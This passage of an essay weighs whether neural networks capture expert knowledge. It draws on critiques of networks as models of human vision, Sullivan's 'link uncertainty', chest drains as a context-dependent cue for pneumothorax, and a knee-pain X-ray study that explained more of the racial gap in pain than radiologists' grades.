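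Other differences between people and networks remain even when the comparison is fair. Nine networks performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial. Neither poor eyesight nor a restricted choice of answers could explain this failure.

The argument is a reason not to read too much into a failed test, including the tests that expose shortcuts. In the mammogram filtering study, the networks did badly on blurred soft tissue lesions mainly because blurred images were new to them. Kina and Petersen's network did far better on the conflicting cases after they rescaled its scores without retraining it, so its competence was better than its original performance. The illustrative calculation gave a model with the knowledge only a 0.80 chance of passing because such a model can fail for reasons like these.

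But hidden competence is an easy excuse for a model's failure, and anyone who offers it should have to identify the obstacle, remove it and show that the model then succeeds. Competence that a model doesn't display also doesn't help patients. A hospital that used the uncorrected pneumothorax network would have missed the same untreated patients whatever the network had learned.

### Prediction and mechanism

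Networks can classify photographs of objects as accurately as people, and they predict people's mistakes and brain activity better than other models do. Many researchers have therefore concluded that networks are the best available models of human vision. *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2022) rejects that conclusion, arguing that good predictions don't entail a shared mechanism. It gives Guest and Martin's example of a digital clock, which perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock but works in an entirely different way.

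Bowers and colleagues mainly object to how researchers test the networks. Brain-Score, a widely used benchmark, ranks networks by how well they predict people's and monkeys' responses to many varied images. One of its datasets includes both photographs and line drawings of objects. Comparing responses to the two could show how much a viewer relies on shape, but Brain-Score averages over them, which discards that information. Bowers and colleagues want researchers to run controlled experiments instead, changing one feature at a time and checking whether people and networks respond alike.

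Mayo describes an experiment of this kind. People and networks had to learn to sort objects by the arrangement of their parts, such as which part was above the other, without being told the rule. The networks seemed to do as well as the people. Then the researchers swapped the positions of the parts. People changed their answers but the networks did not, so the networks had been relying on the parts rather than their arrangement.

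In a comment on the same Error Statistics post, Bowers discusses a newer model, Centaur, which predicts how people behave in psychology experiments. It outperformed specialised cognitive models in 159 of 160 experiments. But when Bowers's team gave it a memory test, it often recalled 256 digits, while people recall about seven. In a reaction-time task, it also produced accurate responses in one millisecond, or in any other time the team asked for.

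*Nature*, which had published the Centaur paper, declined to publish the criticism. According to Bowers, the editor replied that Centaur's developers had acknowledged that it is not a theory, and that nobody should expect it to match people in extreme situations. Bowers answers that it is not extreme to expect a model of human memory to have a limited memory. He also argues that reviewers prefer papers that report similarities between networks and people. He is describing rejections of his own work, but if he is right, the published record makes networks look more human than they are.

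The paper on vision drew many commentaries. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) defend networks as a general framework for psychology that lets researchers study human cognition broadly while still attending to individual findings. Other commentators, including a developer of Brain-Score, object that the critics offer no alternative model. These are good reasons to keep working with networks, but they don't justify inferring from a network's agreement with people that it works as they do. The best available model could still reach its answers in a way that people don't.

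A model and an expert can give the same answers, use the same evidence or process that evidence in the same way. Bowers and colleagues are mostly concerned with whether they process it in the same way, which is a stronger claim than that the model has captured expert knowledge. A different mechanism doesn't in itself rule out the weaker claim. A model that measured the heart on an X-ray by a method no radiologist uses would still have captured what radiologists know about enlarged hearts, provided its answer changed with the size of the heart as theirs would. But the experiments Bowers and colleagues recommend are also the right ones for finding out which evidence a model uses.

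### Evidence that links a model to the disease

Sullivan asks what people can learn about the world from a model whose inner workings they can't follow. She argues that opacity matters less than most people think, and that the main obstacle is what she calls link uncertainty, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the patterns in the model to the thing it is supposed to be about.

Sullivan compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque. One distinguishes melanoma from harmless moles. Its link to the disease is strong because dermatologists have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer. Another, Deep Patient, predicts future diagnoses from medical records, but had unexpected trouble predicting diabetes without complications. Its developers suspected this was because doctors test for diabetes in routine check-ups, so having had the test revealed little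 about a patient. She infers that the model partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests, which leaves its link to the disease itself uncertain.

The last network predicts sexual orientation from dating-site photographs, using labels based on what users stated on the site. Given five photographs of each person, it had an AUC of 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women. Its developers offered this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But they also said that many of the features it used were cultural, such as grooming and the way people pose for profile pictures. Those features have nothing to do with hormones, so the high score didn't explain where sexual orientation comes from.

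The melanoma example is weaker than Sullivan suggests. A doctor needs evidence that moles reveal cancer and also that the particular network relies on the mole, and the first doesn't establish the second. DeepDerm, one of the five classifiers that DeGrave and colleagues audited, is a reproduction of the network Sullivan discusses, and its scores fell when they tinted the whole picture pink.

Sullivan accepts that people need some general knowledge of how a model works, and she suggests that saliency maps can reveal when a model relies on a proxy, such as snow in photographs of wolves. Adebayo and colleagues later found that saliency maps often fail to reveal cues that nobody suspects. Philosophers are still debating Sullivan's account. Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, notes that many others share her view and proposes treating machine-learning models as phenomenological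 models, which describe how something behaves without explaining it.

### When experts rely on context too

All of these arguments depend on being able to tell an expert's reason from a shortcut, and the difference isn't always clear. Radiologists read an X-ray knowing why the doctor ordered it, whether the patient has a fever and what last week's X-ray looked like. A radiologist who sees a chest drain will also infer that somebody has probably found a pneumothorax.

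Treating a chest drain as evidence of a pneumothorax is sound. In the X-rays that Li and colleagues used, drains appeared in 74% of patients with a pneumothorax and 11% of those without. Suppose a patient's lungs suggest a 50% chance of pneumothorax, and the drain is independent of that evidence. By Bayes' rule, a drain should raise the probability to 87%, and its absence should lower it to 23%.

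But the calculation is correct only for patients like those. In an emergency department, patients who haven't been treated yet don't have drains, so the absence of one shouldn't move the probability from 50%. A model that still lowers it to 23% will miss people who need help. A radiologist would know to ignore the missing drain, but a model can't learn this from the labels alone.

Whether a chest drain is a reason or a shortcut depends on the task. It is excellent evidence for a researcher searching an archive for past cases of pneumothorax. It is useless to a doctor checking whether a treated lung has re-expanded, since every such patient has one. Relying on it is dangerous in a system meant to catch missed cases, because those patients usually haven't been given a drain. A feature can serve as a reason if it will be present and mean the same thing when someone needs the answer. Whoever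 receives the answer must also know that the model used the feature, or they may count the same fact twice.

It would also be unfair to hold models to a standard that experts don't meet. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", Buckner's term for scoring a machine against an inflated picture of human ability. Essay raters, for example, tend to give longer essays higher scores, which may partly reflect a bias towards length. A model that shares this bias has captured how the raters judge, but the bias isn't knowledge. Researchers can avoid an inflated standard by giving experts the same test as the model, as the mammogram filtering study did.

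### Signals that experts miss

A model may also rely on different evidence from experts because it has found something they overlook. The best example is a 2021 study of knee pain by researchers at Stanford, Harvard and other institutions. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than other patients, even when radiologists judge their arthritis equally severe. One explanation is that the extra pain comes from outside the knee, such as from stress. Another is that radiologists' standard scale, which doctors developed decades ago in white British populations, misses causes of pain inside the knee.

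The researchers trained a network on X-rays of 2,877 patients and tested it on 1,295 others. The main label was each patient's own pain score from a questionnaire, where 0 is the worst pain and 100 is no pain. As a secondary task, the network learned to predict the radiologists' grades and 18 other features they had recorded, so it could build on what radiologists already knew.

| Measure of severity | Share of variation in pain explained | Racial gap in pain after adjusting for severity |
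|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10.6 points |
| Radiologists' grade | 10% | 9.7 points |
| Network's score | 16% | 6.1 points |

The radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the racial gap and the network's scores for 43%. When the researchers divided the network's scores into five categories to match the radiologists' scale, the scores agreed with the radiologists' grades on only 49% of knees. A developer who judged the network by its agreement with radiologists would have rejected it.

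There is good reason to be suspicious of this result, because the X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, whose images let other networks predict who drank beer. But the network's scores still predicted pain after the researchers adjusted for the clinic, the time of the visit, age, weight and other variables. The researchers also retrained the network five times, leaving out one of the five clinics each time, and tested it on the missing clinic. On average it explained 13% of the variation in pain there, compared with 10% for the radiologists' grades, so marks peculiar to one clinic can't explain its advantage.

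Race is a harder problem because networks can recognise it from X-rays. A network that did so could predict more pain for Black patients without finding anything wrong with their knees, and its scores would then seem to explain the gap. The researchers found that the scores also predicted pain within each racial group, so the network must detect more than race. But it could still rely partly on race, which would inflate the 43%.

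In another, more reassuring experiment, they trained a version on data with no Black patients, so it had almost no opportunity to learn a link between being Black and being in pain. It still accounted for about a fifth of the gap, 2.3 times as much as the radiologists' grades did. Versions trained on equally large but more diverse groups accounted for 4.9 times as much as the grades. That further improvement may come partly from recognising race and partly from learning signs of damage that are more common in Black patients.

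The network has therefore probably found real signs of painful damage that the radiologists' scale leaves out. The researchers couldn't identify these signs or test whether they should change treatment. Using the network's scores in place of the radiologists' grades would raise the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for replacement surgery from 11% to 22%, but nobody in the study had surgery based on the network's scores.
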